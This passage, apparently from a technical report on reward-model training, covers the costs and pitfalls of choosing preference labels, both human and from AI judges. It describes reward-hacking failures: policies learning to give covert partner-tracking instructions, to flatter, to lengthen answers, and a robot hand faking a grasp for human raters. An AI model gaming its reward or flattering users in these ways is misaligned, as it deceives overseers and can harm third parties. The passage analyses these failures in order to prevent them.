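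Experiments with real human labels have a similar gap. Gleave and Irving, like Melo and colleagues, reused labels that people had provided years earlier, so both sets of results reflect human disagreement but not the time people took to label or the delay between batches.

A developer can measure h cheaply on its own contract by mixing random and selected pairs in one batch, without telling annotators which is which, and comparing the times and discard rates. If the standard deviation of the times is as large as their average, a thousand pairs of each kind give the ratio of the times to within about 9%.

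Measuring g costs far more. In the earlier example with 10 points of avoidable error, a factor of 1.5 improves accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. If the two reward models being compared disagree on a fifth of all pairs, detecting that difference reliably takes about 26,000 random test comparisons. At $5 each, that is $130,000, more than twice the $50,000 the rule would save. Comparing predicted probabilities instead of counting right and wrong answers would take fewer test comparisons, and the developer could reuse the test set. Even so, many developers will have to take g from published experiments, most of which used simulated labellers.

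## Choosing who labels: crowd worker, expert or AI judge

AI judges are also an alternative to human annotators, and the cheapest cost less than a tenth of a cent per label. A developer therefore has to decide whether to label a pair and who should label it, and the reward model's uncertainty can guide both decisions. If its uncertainty about a pair is low, the model's own prediction may be good enough. Otherwise, the developer can send the pair to an AI judge, a general annotator at $3.75 a label or an expert at $82.50.

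### The price of an AI label

An AI judge has to read the same text as a human labeler. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the conversation and both answers total about 6,000 characters, or 1,500 tokens at four characters per token. The newest models use about 30% more tokens than older ones for the same text, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, which brings the total to about 2,000. Suppose the instructions add 500 tokens and the judge writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before its verdict. Users can't switch off Haiku 5.5's reasoning (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*). The table uses Anthropic's latest prices.

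| Judge | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Price per label | Labels for the price of one from a general annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.00075 | 5,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $0.015 | 250 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $0.03 | 125 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.06 | 62 |

AI judges can favour whichever answer comes first, so a careful developer has each pair judged twice, with the order swapped the second time. This doubles the price, but Anthropic's 50% discount for work submitted in batches cancels the increase.

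Labelling a million pairs with Haiku would cost $750, about as much as 49 usable comparisons from general annotators. At that price there is little point in choosing which pairs the AI should label. Labelling the same pairs with Fable 5.2 would cost $60,000, so choosing among them could still save money.

These prices will soon be out of date. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI (Roodman and Bye, 2026). In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004. Prices fall about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, and about 4.7-fold a year two years later.

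The benchmarks cover maths, science and games, so the price of good judging may fall at a different rate. As a rough check, Haiku's predecessor cost ten times as much per token a year earlier, or about eight times as much per label once the extra tokens are counted. If the price of judging falls 13-fold a year, a label as good as today's from Fable 5.2 will cost about half a cent in a year. Meanwhile, the highest rates for human annotators have been rising.

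### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Speed can matter more than price, because during reinforcement learning the policy keeps writing new answers that need scores immediately, and a judge that reasons at length is much slower than a reward model. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) therefore used the judge only for pairs where the reward model was uncertain. Their reward model reads both answers together and outputs a predicted score difference and an uncertainty u, calculated much like the Bayesian last layer's. This uncertainty is close to 1 for pairs that resemble the training data and higher for unfamiliar ones. If u is below a threshold, they keep the reward model's prediction. Otherwise, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, decides which answer is better or declares a tie.

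They chose u because it measures epistemic uncertainty, and a judge's opinion won't help much where the uncertainty is aleatoric.

The reward model had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 6,766 human-labelled pairs. The table compares the combined system's accuracy on two benchmarks with its accuracy when the same number of randomly chosen pairs went to the judge.

| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | No judge | Random pairs sent | Uncertain pairs sent | All pairs sent |
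|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 87.3% | 87.5% | 89.2% | 92.3% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 87.3% | 89.1% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 68.0% | 70.0% | 71.6% | 88.1% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 68.0% | 77.1% | 81.9% | 88.1% |

With random routing, the expected gain is proportional to the share of pairs sent to the judge. On RM-Bench, sending the most uncertain 44.1% of pairs achieved 69% of the possible gain. Random routing would have to send 69% of the pairs to do as well, so the label efficiency factor for calls to the judge is about 1.6. On RewardBench, the factor is about 4 when 9.2% of the pairs go to the judge and about 2 when 42.5% do.

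Sending the judge the 10.7% of RM-Bench pairs where the reward model was least certain added 3.6 points, and sending the same share at random added 2.0. Perfect targeting would have added 10.7 points, because every pair sent would be one that the reward model got wrong and the judge got right.

The judge also took longer on uncertain pairs than on the same number of random pairs. The difference was about 19% with 44.1% of RM-Bench routed, and ranged from 3% to 70% across the other settings. So h in the break-even rule can be above 1 even for an AI judge, if it reasons before answering. Uncertainty-guided routing was still a better use of time than random routing.

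The effect on a trained policy was smaller. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the policy's win rate was 28.1% with no judge, 28.5% with about 18% of pairs routed to the judge at random, and 29.8% with about 18% routed by uncertainty. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, random routing scored slightly higher than uncertainty routing at the smallest budget.

The judge helped most in maths and code. When it labelled everything, accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 59.5% to 95.7% in maths and from 54.2% to 87.8% in code, compared with 67.1% to 76.8% in chat and 91.2% to 92.0% in safety. Where answers can be shown to be right or wrong, a developer should probably try an AI judge before paying a person.

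Xu, Lu and colleagues show that uncertainty can be used to find pairs where a second opinion helps. They did not train the reward model on the judge's verdicts, so their experiment doesn't measure how much the model would learn from those labels. For future work, they suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators.

### Human labels where the AI judge is probably wrong

Other researchers have split a dataset's labels between people and AI. In 2024, Miranda and colleagues trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform after learning from a given mixture of human and AI labels, then picked the mixture with the best prediction. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, a project led from Microsoft, instead looked for pairs that the AI had probably mislabelled:

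1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. The reward model scores both answers in each pair. The score of the answer GPT-4o preferred, minus the score of the other, shows how strongly the reward model agrees with the label.
3. The method keeps labels with strong agreement and reverses those with strong disagreement, without asking anyone. People label pairs where the disagreement is milder.
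4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, repeated several times to give them more weight, and on the AI labels with strong agreement. It leaves out many of the doubtful ones. The loop then starts again from the second step.

Suppose the cut-off for strong agreement is 2.5 points. A pair with a difference of +3 keeps its label, a pair at −3 gets the opposite label, and a pair at −0.5 may go to a person. A reward model can contradict a label it was trained on because it learns the general pattern, which an isolated mistake by GPT-4o doesn't fit.

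On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% when humans labeled 6% of the pairs. On Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when humans labeled 7%. Policies trained on the resulting data beat their starting model 58.1% of the time on the Anthropic data and 62.3% on the Reddit summaries, compared with 55.7% and 60.2% for policies trained entirely on human labels. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this lead to their filtering, which removes noisy labels.

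The same number of human labels on random pairs helped much less. With targeting, the gain in accuracy per human label was 15.9 times as large on the Anthropic data and 5.3 times as large on the summaries. But the random baseline mixed its human labels in with GPT-4o's without the extra weight or the filtering, so these factors reflect more than the choice of pairs. With targeting alone, five rounds raised accuracy on the Anthropic data from 75.0% to only 75.8%, compared with 87.7% when the extra weight and filtering were included. Random human labels might also have done much better with the same weighting and filtering.

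The accuracies are also suspiciously high for human preferences. Anthropic's reward models, trained on 80,000 helpfulness comparisons, predicted annotators' choices about 72% of the time. So the human labels in this experiment were probably much cleaner or more predictable than usual. With ordinary labels, a person's correction would often be wrong, and 6% might not be enough.

### General annotators or experts

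A developer who does need a person still has to choose which one. Three well-known RLHF projects treated all their feedback as coming from a single person, although annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time, as Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, point out. They describe each annotator by a price and a number β, which measures how reliably that person picks the better answer:

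P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

At β = 0 the person answers at random, and at a very high β they nearly always pick the better answer. Setting β = 1 gives the Bradley-Terry formula.

The most reliable annotator isn't always the most informative. As before, a label carries β²p(1 − p) units of information about the score difference, where p is that annotator's chance of picking the first answer. On an evenly matched pair, a label from someone with β = 2 carries 1 unit, compared with 0.25 from someone with β = 1. But if the answers are 3 points apart, it carries only 0.010 units, compared with 0.045. The annotator with β = 2 then picks the better answer almost every time, which reveals little about how much better it is. The annotator with β = 1 makes occasional mistakes, and their frequency helps indicate the size of the gap.

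*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) uses this effect to choose an annotator for each question, assuming that the developer already knows everyone's β. It draws the questions at random, but notes that its method would combine easily with existing rules for choosing them. Liu, Shi and Sun took that step in 2024 by extending D-optimal design to choose the conversation and the annotator together. In the notation used earlier, a simple rule of this kind would look for the largest

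β²p(1 − p)u² ÷ price

with a separate β for each subject, since a tax lawyer may be no better than anyone else at judging Python. If both annotators face an even pair, an expert whose label costs 22 times as much needs a β about 4.7 times as high to be worth it.

Freedman and colleagues tested a method that also decides when to stop asking and act on what it has learned. In their main simulation, a system recommends conferences to a student and can ask three professors which kinds of paper are relevant. Choosing which professor to ask worked much better than picking one at random. But the first two professors had β values of 0 and 0.01, so even on the easiest question the second was right only about 52% of the time. The simulation mostly shows the value of avoiding useless annotators, and provides little evidence about choosing between competent ones at different prices.

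In a second experiment, the "teachers" were COVID-19 tests of varying cost and accuracy, and the system had to find the best of several vaccines. Never testing anyone earned slightly more reward on average, probably because it avoided the cost of the tests, but it didn't identify the best vaccine. A developer who judges feedback only by its short-term return could likewise skip the feedback needed to find the best option.

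If the developer only wants to know which answer is better, several cheap labels can replace one expensive one. When general annotators are right 70% of the time, the majority of 15 is right 95% of the time, and 15 labels cost about $56. When they are right 60% of the time, it takes about 65 labels, or $244, to reach the same accuracy. A label from an expert who is right 95% of the time costs $82.50, so the expert is cheaper once general annotators are right less than about two-thirds of the time. This assumes that general annotators make their mistakes independently.

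### Fewer human labels, but dearer ones

Replacing 93% of human labels with AI labels saves less than 93% of the labeling cost, because the remaining pairs are likely to be the expensive ones. Suppose a developer wants 50,000 usable comparisons. General annotators can label 93% of them at $15.19 each, and the other 7% need experts at $334.13 each. Suppose also that Fable 5.2 can label the easy pairs as well as people do.

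| | All human | AI for the easy pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 46,500 easy pairs | $706,000 | $3,000 |
| 3,500 hard pairs | $1,169,000 | $1,169,000 |
| Total | $1,876,000 | $1,172,000 |
| Average price of a human comparison | $38 | $334 |

The developer buys 93% fewer human comparisons but spends only 37% less. Cheaper AI labels would barely increase the saving, because AI labels already make up less than 1% of the remaining bill. The saving would be about 82% if hard pairs cost only three times as much as easy ones, and 93% if they cost the same.

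Pairs that an AI judge gets wrong may still be cheap for people to label. *RLTHF* is meant partly for companies that adapt a model to their own preferences, and an employee who knows the house style may label in seconds a pair that GPT-4o couldn't label reliably. But a lawyer may need half an hour to find a subtle legal error. A developer can estimate the cost by having people label a few hundred of the selected pairs before signing a large contract.

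Labeling all 3,500 hard pairs would cost about $53,000 if general annotators could judge them at the usual price. That is roughly a tenth the size of the small deals Lambert describes, and a buyer with such a small contract might wait longer or pay more per label.

Once AI has labeled the easy pairs, choosing among the rest by uncertainty may also save fewer labels, because few pairs with an obvious outcome are left to skip. But each label it saves is worth more, at $334.

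### When the judge and the reward model share a bias

The calculation assumes that the AI labels on the easy pairs are correct. If GPT-4o consistently prefers answers with a confident tone, a reward model trained on its labels will learn the same preference, and its scores will strongly match those labels. *RLTHF* then keeps the labels and sends other pairs to people. If GPT-4o correctly chooses a more modest answer but the reward model scores the confident one much higher, *RLTHF* may reverse the correct label.

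Routing by uncertainty also misses errors that the reward model makes with confidence. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where style is a misleading clue, the reward model alone was right 44.9% of the time, worse than guessing, while the judge alone was right 78.9% of the time. Sending the judge the most uncertain 44.1% of all the benchmark's pairs raised accuracy on this part to only 65.3%, because the reward model was confident about many of the pairs it got wrong, so they never reached the judge. The judge could have corrected many of these errors. If it shared the reward model's bias, even sending it every pair wouldn't help.

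*RLTHF* does include one human check on its trusted labels. Before the first round of corrections, people look at a random sample of the pairs with strong agreement, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 100 pairs in a dataset of 100,000. If a shared bias had spoiled 2% of the trusted labels, the check would find about two of the bad ones, which would be easy to mistake for ordinary disagreement between people.

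## Errors the reward model is confident about

Uncertainty-guided selection spends the annotation budget on pairs where the reward model is uncertain. If the model is confident in the wrong answer, no annotator sees the pair to correct it. Pair C in the earlier table of selection rules is an example, since all five ensemble members assigned the wrong answer a probability of 95%. Such errors may be few, but they remain in the reward model when the policy is trained on it.

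### How a rule can skip a harmful category

Suppose a pool contains 10,000 pairs of answers. In 4,000, the prompt asks for a poem. In 5,980, it asks for help with a phone, such as how to share a location with family, and annotators nearly always prefer the fuller answer. In the remaining 20, it asks how to track a partner's phone without the partner noticing. These prompts are worded like the ordinary phone questions, but annotators prefer the refusal.

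The developer starts with 100 random labels, which have an 82% chance of including no pairs about covert tracking. Every member of the ensemble learns from ordinary phone questions that labelers prefer the fuller answer, and applies this to covert tracking with 97% confidence. The developer then buys 400 labels a round, always for the pairs with the highest variance. Suppose each round halves the variance on poems.

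| Round | Variance on poems | Variance on both kinds of phone question | Labels for poems | Labels for covert tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.001 | 400 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.001 | 400 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 400 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.00075 | 0.001 | 0 | about 1 |

After five rounds, the developer has bought 2,000 labels, all for poems. The same number of randomly chosen labels would have included about four for covert tracking, with a 1% chance of including none. In round 7 the rule starts selecting phone questions, but it can't distinguish the two kinds, so it selects covert tracking no more often than chance.

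Meanwhile the policy learns to give full instructions for covert tracking, because the reward model scores them highly.

### How common confident errors are

*CAMEL* (2026) found that reward models' errors were concentrated where their confidence was low. It compared confidence with accuracy for six language models acting as reward models, on three training sets and two benchmarks, and accuracy rose steadily with confidence in every combination. This supports spending most of a budget on pairs the model is unsure about.

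Asking humans about the pairs a reward model is least certain of also increases the share of remaining errors that are confident. Suppose a reward model is confident about 70% of pairs and right on 97% of those, and doubtful about the other 30% and right on 65% of those. Out of 100 pairs it gets 12.6 wrong, and 2.1 of those errors (17%) are confident. If selection removes two-thirds of the doubtful errors, 5.6 errors remain, and the 2.1 confident ones make up 38% of them.

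Confidence can also be misleading in one category without the average showing it, as happened with Xu, Lu and colleagues' reward model on the hardest part of RM-Bench. Gleave and Irving found only a weak correlation between disagreement and error, which is consistent with many such cases.

Labels can fix at least some of these errors once somebody finds them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) steered a language model towards answers that a reward model would score wrongly. Training with a small share (5%) of such examples made the reward model more robust to unfamiliar variations, with little loss of usefulness. The paper claims only that the existing preference data had left gaps that further examples could close, not that the resulting model was robust to everything.

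### Errors that a whole ensemble shares

An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested how different the members need to be. They pretrained a T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

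The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they differed when used to pick the best of several answers. Given 16 answers, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different winners more than half the time. Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining also gave better results than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. When the largest models picked the best summary of a Reddit post, the pretraining ensemble's choice beat an ordinary summary 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model.

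Even the pretraining ensembles shared some errors. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, a chatbot gave about half its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more of the original post. Policies trained to summarize news accurately wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which reduced the opportunities for factual errors.

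Disagreement might still have caught some of these errors. The share of lists rose to about half for only three of the five members, so the other two might have disagreed about lists. But all five drove the news summaries towards fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They warn that epistemic neural networks, which Google DeepMind later used to choose labels, may have the same fault.

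Newer and better models still have this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. They did so substantially more often when they came from the same developer or shared a base architecture, and also when they were more accurate. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes AI judges that reward answers consisting only of punctuation, or of a stock opening with no reasoning after it. Judges from different model families can share these errors, so adding another company's model to an ensemble may not expose them.

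Afrin and Shihab give the objection an exact form. Suppose each of J reward models scores an answer as its true quality plus a shared error c plus an individual error u. If the errors are independent of one another, then

variance of the ensemble's average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

average disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u)

The shared error, c, doesn't appear in the formula for disagreement, which depends only on the members' individual errors, u. With five members, Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.1, the average error has a variance of 1.02 and the disagreement is 0.08. With no shared error and Var(u) = 1, the variance of the average error is only 0.2, but the disagreement is 0.8. A rule that requests human labels where disagreement is highest would choose the second case, even though the ensemble's average is far more reliable there.

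An error shared by every member of an ensemble can't be detected from their scores alone. If an answer's true quality were one point lower and every member's error one point higher, all the scores would be the same. Only outside evidence, such as a human label, can distinguish the two cases. Adding members doesn't remove the shared error either. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy it trains approaches the one that the members' shared bias would produce.

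### What confident mistakes do to label selection

Confident mistakes can do damage when a developer buys only some of the labels, as a related training method shows. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on maths problems without a reward model. The policy answered each problem eight times, and training rewarded the answers that agreed with the majority. Scores improved at first and then collapsed. Rewarding a wrong majority answer made it more common, so the majority was wrong more often in later rounds. Training stayed stable when the researchers left out the problems where the majority was wrong.

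They then obtained the correct answer to 20% of the problems and kept using the majority answer for the rest. The table shows average scores on six maths benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3.

| Correct answers bought | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20%, at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20%, highest entropy | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
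| 20%, lowest probability | 22.2 | 32.7 | 36.2 |
| 20%, largest predicted correction | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Choosing by entropy or low probability did about as well as choosing at random, and all three did little better than buying nothing. An entropy rule can miss errors the reward model is confident about. Suppose seven of the eight answers to a problem are 12 and one is 15, which is correct. The entropy is only 0.54 bits, so the rule will probably not select the problem. Training standardises the rewards across the eight answers, which gives each wrong answer a signal of +0.38 and the correct one −2.65. Buying the correct answer would reverse these signs.

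Now suppose three answers are 12, two are 15 and the other three are all different. The entropy is 2.16 bits, so the rule is much more likely to trigger a purchase of the correct answer. But buying it changes the training signals by about 15% less than for the first problem.

The successful method predicts the size of this change before buying a correct answer. It trains two small classifiers on the correct answers bought so far. One estimates whether the majority answer is right, using the policy's internal activations, the lengths of its answers and the split of the votes. The other estimates how much a correction would change the training signals. The method then keeps the majority answers rated most likely to be right, buys correct answers where the expected correction is largest, and drops the remaining problems.

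Dropping those problems probably accounts for a good part of the gain. The random, entropy and low-probability rules all did better when training used only the answers bought under each rule, although the classifier method still beat most of these variants. The method also can't correct a unanimous mistake. If all eight answers agree, standardising gives each a signal of zero whether they are right or wrong, so the predicted correction is zero too.

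The same idea could work for reward models, with a separate classifier that predicts which of the model's confident judgements a person would disagree with. But the classifier would have to learn from noisy human comparisons, whereas a maths problem has one correct answer.

### Why training the policy makes these errors worse

A confident error that affects one answer in a thousand hardly changes a reward model's accuracy, but training can make those answers common. Under the penalised objective described at the start, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 0.1% of the starting model's answers have a feature that the reward model overrates by 2 points, and all other answers get the same score.

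| Penalty (β) | Share of answers with the overrated feature after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 75% |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the general result that the loss from reward errors grows exponentially as the errors get larger or the penalty gets weaker.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human annotators, so its scores counted as the truth. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its labels, and then optimised policies against them. As the policies moved away from their starting point, the true reward rose, peaked and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the true gain:

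true gain = d × (a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mostly to answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy will then write answers far longer than anyone wants. Larger reward models and more labels both improved the true reward.

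Later work says more about how many labels a developer needs. In the theory by Aouad and colleagues, the true gain can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers' quality, K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm sets the safe distance discussed earlier. With 100,000 comparisons, it is 9.9 if p is 10%, but only 1.1 if p is 0.001%. This suggests that a divergence limit that suits common questions could let the policy drift much too far on rare ones. The theory exaggerates the difference, because it treats the quality of each answer as an independent draw, while real reward models learn something about rare questions from similar common ones.

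### Errors that annotators share

Human labels can correct the reward model's confident errors on rare harmful requests, such as covert tracking, because annotators would choose correctly if they saw the pair of responses. Errors involving flattery or hidden flaws are harder to correct, because annotators may make the same mistake as the reward model. When they do, more human labels do not help, however the pairs are chosen.

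Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project in which researchers collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and got a model that simply copied the opening sentences of the source text. The researchers blamed time pressure, since a copied sentence is a quick sign that a summary is accurate. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Their own experiment treated a large reward model's labels as correct by definition, so it leaves out this kind of error.

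Flattery could work the same way. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan, and 60% of annotators prefer an answer that praises it to one that points out its problems. As labels accumulate, the reward model's prediction will approach 60%, which means the flattering answer's reward is 0.41 points higher. A selection rule with a label efficiency factor of 10 would produce the same error with a tenth of the labels.

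When a flaw is hidden, the result depends on who labels. Suppose one of two programs has a security hole but looks tidier. Annotators who notice the hole always reject that program, and 70% of those who miss it prefer it. If 20% of general annotators notice, the unsafe program wins 56% of the labels (0.8 × 0.7). If 60% of experts notice, it wins only 28%. The safe program wins a majority once about 29% of annotators notice the hole, so a developer with general annotators would need better annotators, or more time per label, before more labels could help.

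Collecting more opinions doesn't necessarily reveal the problem either. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in a single outside check looks exactly like an error that all the reward models share. A second check can separate the two if its noise is independent of the first, but the noise isn't independent when annotators settle close calls by the same habit. Afrin and Shihab suggest using checks that work in different ways, such as a program that verifies the answer and an AI judge from outside the ensemble.

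### What online labelling, diversity and random choice can fix

Online labelling weakens the objection considerably. If the policy starts writing everything as a list, new comparisons will include lists, and annotators can reject them. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning also made reward models disagree more, especially those with different pretraining, so disagreement would help identify some of the new errors.

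Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If the developer trains a new reward model on fresh labels at k equal stages, the policy can move k times as far before the true reward peaks, and the peak is k times as high. This estimate assumes that a and b stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the stages become too short. It also assumes that the labels are correct, so retraining in stages does not protect against flattery or hidden flaws.

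Some rules also can't leave a category short of labels the way the example did. Asghari and colleagues gave each prompt one label and used uncertainty only to choose which answers to compare, so prompts about covert tracking would get their normal share of labels. But the policy may already have learned to comply. If all sixteen of its answers explain how to track the partner, comparing them can't teach the reward model that refusing is better unless the developer adds a refusal to the candidates. Methods that also choose prompts by disagreement, such as *AERO*, can skip the category altogether.

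Diversity terms favour inputs unlike anything labelled so far, even if every ensemble member is confident about them. This is why Das and colleagues' rule finds the one odd prompt in their theoretical example. The approach works only if the backbone represents harmful requests differently from harmless ones. In the phone example, it represents them similarly, so each label on an ordinary phone question makes requests about covert tracking count as more familiar and moves them further down the labelling queue.

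Uniform sampling has serious limits too. It gives rare errors a chance of being found, but it can miss them and is a poor way to correct them. If a pool of 1.5 million pairs contains 100 from a harmful category, 30,000 random labels will include only two of them on average, and have a 13% chance of including none. Even when the sample includes some, they may be too few to correct the error. In the phone example, uniform sampling would buy about four labels on covert tracking and 1,196 on ordinary phone questions. If the reward model can't tell the two apart, the four labels favoring refusal will lower its confidence in the fuller answer from 97% to only about 96.7%.

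### The miss rate on safety data

No published study seems to have measured how often uncertainty-guided and uniform selection miss rare harmful cases. The closest evidence is the online DPO experiment by Oh and colleagues. On harmlessness prompts with GPT-5 mini as the judge, active selection preserved the models' general abilities better, while random selection produced higher win rates. Neither measure shows how many kinds of harmful answer the labels failed to cover, and their selection rule didn't use disagreement between reward models. The main comparison in *ActiveUltraFeedback* gives each reward model a single overall score on RewardBench 2, which could hide a failure on a small category. The paper recommends that anyone collecting preference data this way also run safety evaluations.

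A direct test would need few human labels. Researchers could hide a known harmful category in a large pool, spend the same budget under each rule, and count how often the resulting reward models score the harmful answer higher in new pairs. If one rule leads to mistakes on 10% of these pairs and the other on 20%, about 200 test pairs would usually be enough to detect the difference. Labeling them at the general annotator's price of $15 per usable comparison would cost about $3,000. Researchers would also have to repeat the selection and training several times, since a single run might include or miss the category by chance.

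## Random checks and deliberate search for hidden errors

A random check sends pairs to annotators regardless of what the reward model predicts, so it can reveal errors the model makes with high confidence. It works well for common errors, but finding rare ones this way is very expensive. A deliberate search can find rare errors for far less money, though it doesn't show how common they are.

### What random checks cost

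If a failure occurs in a share p of comparisons, n random labels will miss it completely with probability (1 − p)^n. To bring that probability down to 5%, the developer needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 comparisons, n is about 30,000, which costs $150,000 at an illustrative $5 a label.

Those labels would probably show that the failure exists, but not how common it is. They would include three cases on average, but could easily include one or six. Estimating the rate to within about 20% takes roughly 100 cases, which requires a million labels and costs $5 million. For an error that affects 5% of comparisons, 1,900 labels give the same precision and cost $9,500.

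Annotators also make mistakes. If they accidentally pick the wrong answer on 2% of pairs, about 600 of 30,000 labels will be wrong, and the reward model's three real failures will look just like these mistakes. To tell them apart, a second annotator would have to recheck every label that contradicts a confident prediction, which might add a few thousand dollars to the cost.

### Sampling by category

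A developer often has some idea where a dangerous failure might be. Suppose questions about phones make up 1% of the pool, and one in 100 of them asks about covert tracking, which the reward model gets wrong. The overall failure rate is again one in 10,000. If the developer samples only phone questions, 300 labels give a 95% chance of seeing the failure. Those labels cost $1,500, compared with $150,000 for the same chance when sampling from the whole pool.

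A sample with extra phone questions gives a distorted picture of the whole pool, so the developer has to reweight it:

overall error rate = Σ (category's share of the pool × error rate in the category's sample)

Suppose the developer labels 1,000 phone pairs and finds 100 errors, then labels 1,000 other pairs and finds 20. The raw error rate is 120 out of 2,000, or 6%. The reweighted rate, which weights each group by its share of all pairs, is 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 2% = 2.08%. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated samples would equal the true rate.

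Checking more heavily where failures are likely can give a much more precise estimate of the overall failure rate than random checks. If phone questions are about 1% of all questions, and a failure affects one in 100 of them but one in a million other questions, the best plan is to spend half the labels on phone questions. The estimate is then as precise as one from about 26 times as many random labels.

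The saving depends on knowing which category contains the failure. If it could be in any of 100 equally large categories, collecting 300 labels from each takes 30,000 labels again.

Reweighting also works only if every pair has some chance of being selected. A rule that always picks the most uncertain pairs never picks those the reward model is confident about, so reweighting its labels can't give the error rate on confident predictions. The developer has to reserve some labels for randomly chosen pairs in every category.

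### Paying people to find errors

In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost looked for errors in two classifiers that helped advertisers avoid web pages with hate speech or adult content. Less than 0.1% of web pages contained hate speech. If a classifier missed 5% of those pages, a random check would have to cover about 20,000 web pages to find one that it missed.

They instead asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to submit pages that the classifier would get wrong. Workers earned 1 cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each error. The bonus rose with the classifier's confidence, and trusted reviewers verified the submissions.

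The design took several attempts. At first, workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the team began showing them the classifier's output immediately. Workers then mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find than hate speech it had missed. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The team therefore created a separate task for each type of error.

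The usual check at the time sampled equal numbers of pages from each level of the classifier's confidence. For adult content, the classifier had misjudged 16% of these pages, compared with just over 25% of the pages that workers submitted. For hate speech, the figures were 9% and 27%. The errors found by the usual check were mostly near misses, whereas in a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless.

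If verifying a submission costs $5, each hate-speech error would cost about $19 to find, including the bonus. If one in four of those errors is high-confidence, each high-confidence error would cost about $75 to find. The errors also seemed systematic, since a new model trained on some of them did well on the rest.

A developer could set the same challenge for a reward model. Annotators would try to write a bad answer that the model scores above a good one, and could see the scores immediately. Their success rate wouldn't measure how common such errors are, because people submit whatever they happen to think of. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives workers more guidance by deriving simple rules that approximate how a model makes its confident predictions, then challenging workers to find exceptions.

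### Exploring groups of confident predictions

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated the choice of what to check. They started with the predictions in which a classifier had more than 65% confidence, and grouped them so that the cases in each group had similar features and similar confidence. They then treated the groups as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to divide coins among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each label is a coin, each group is a machine, and an error is a win:

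utility of a label = (1 if it reveals an error, otherwise 0) − 0.2 × cost

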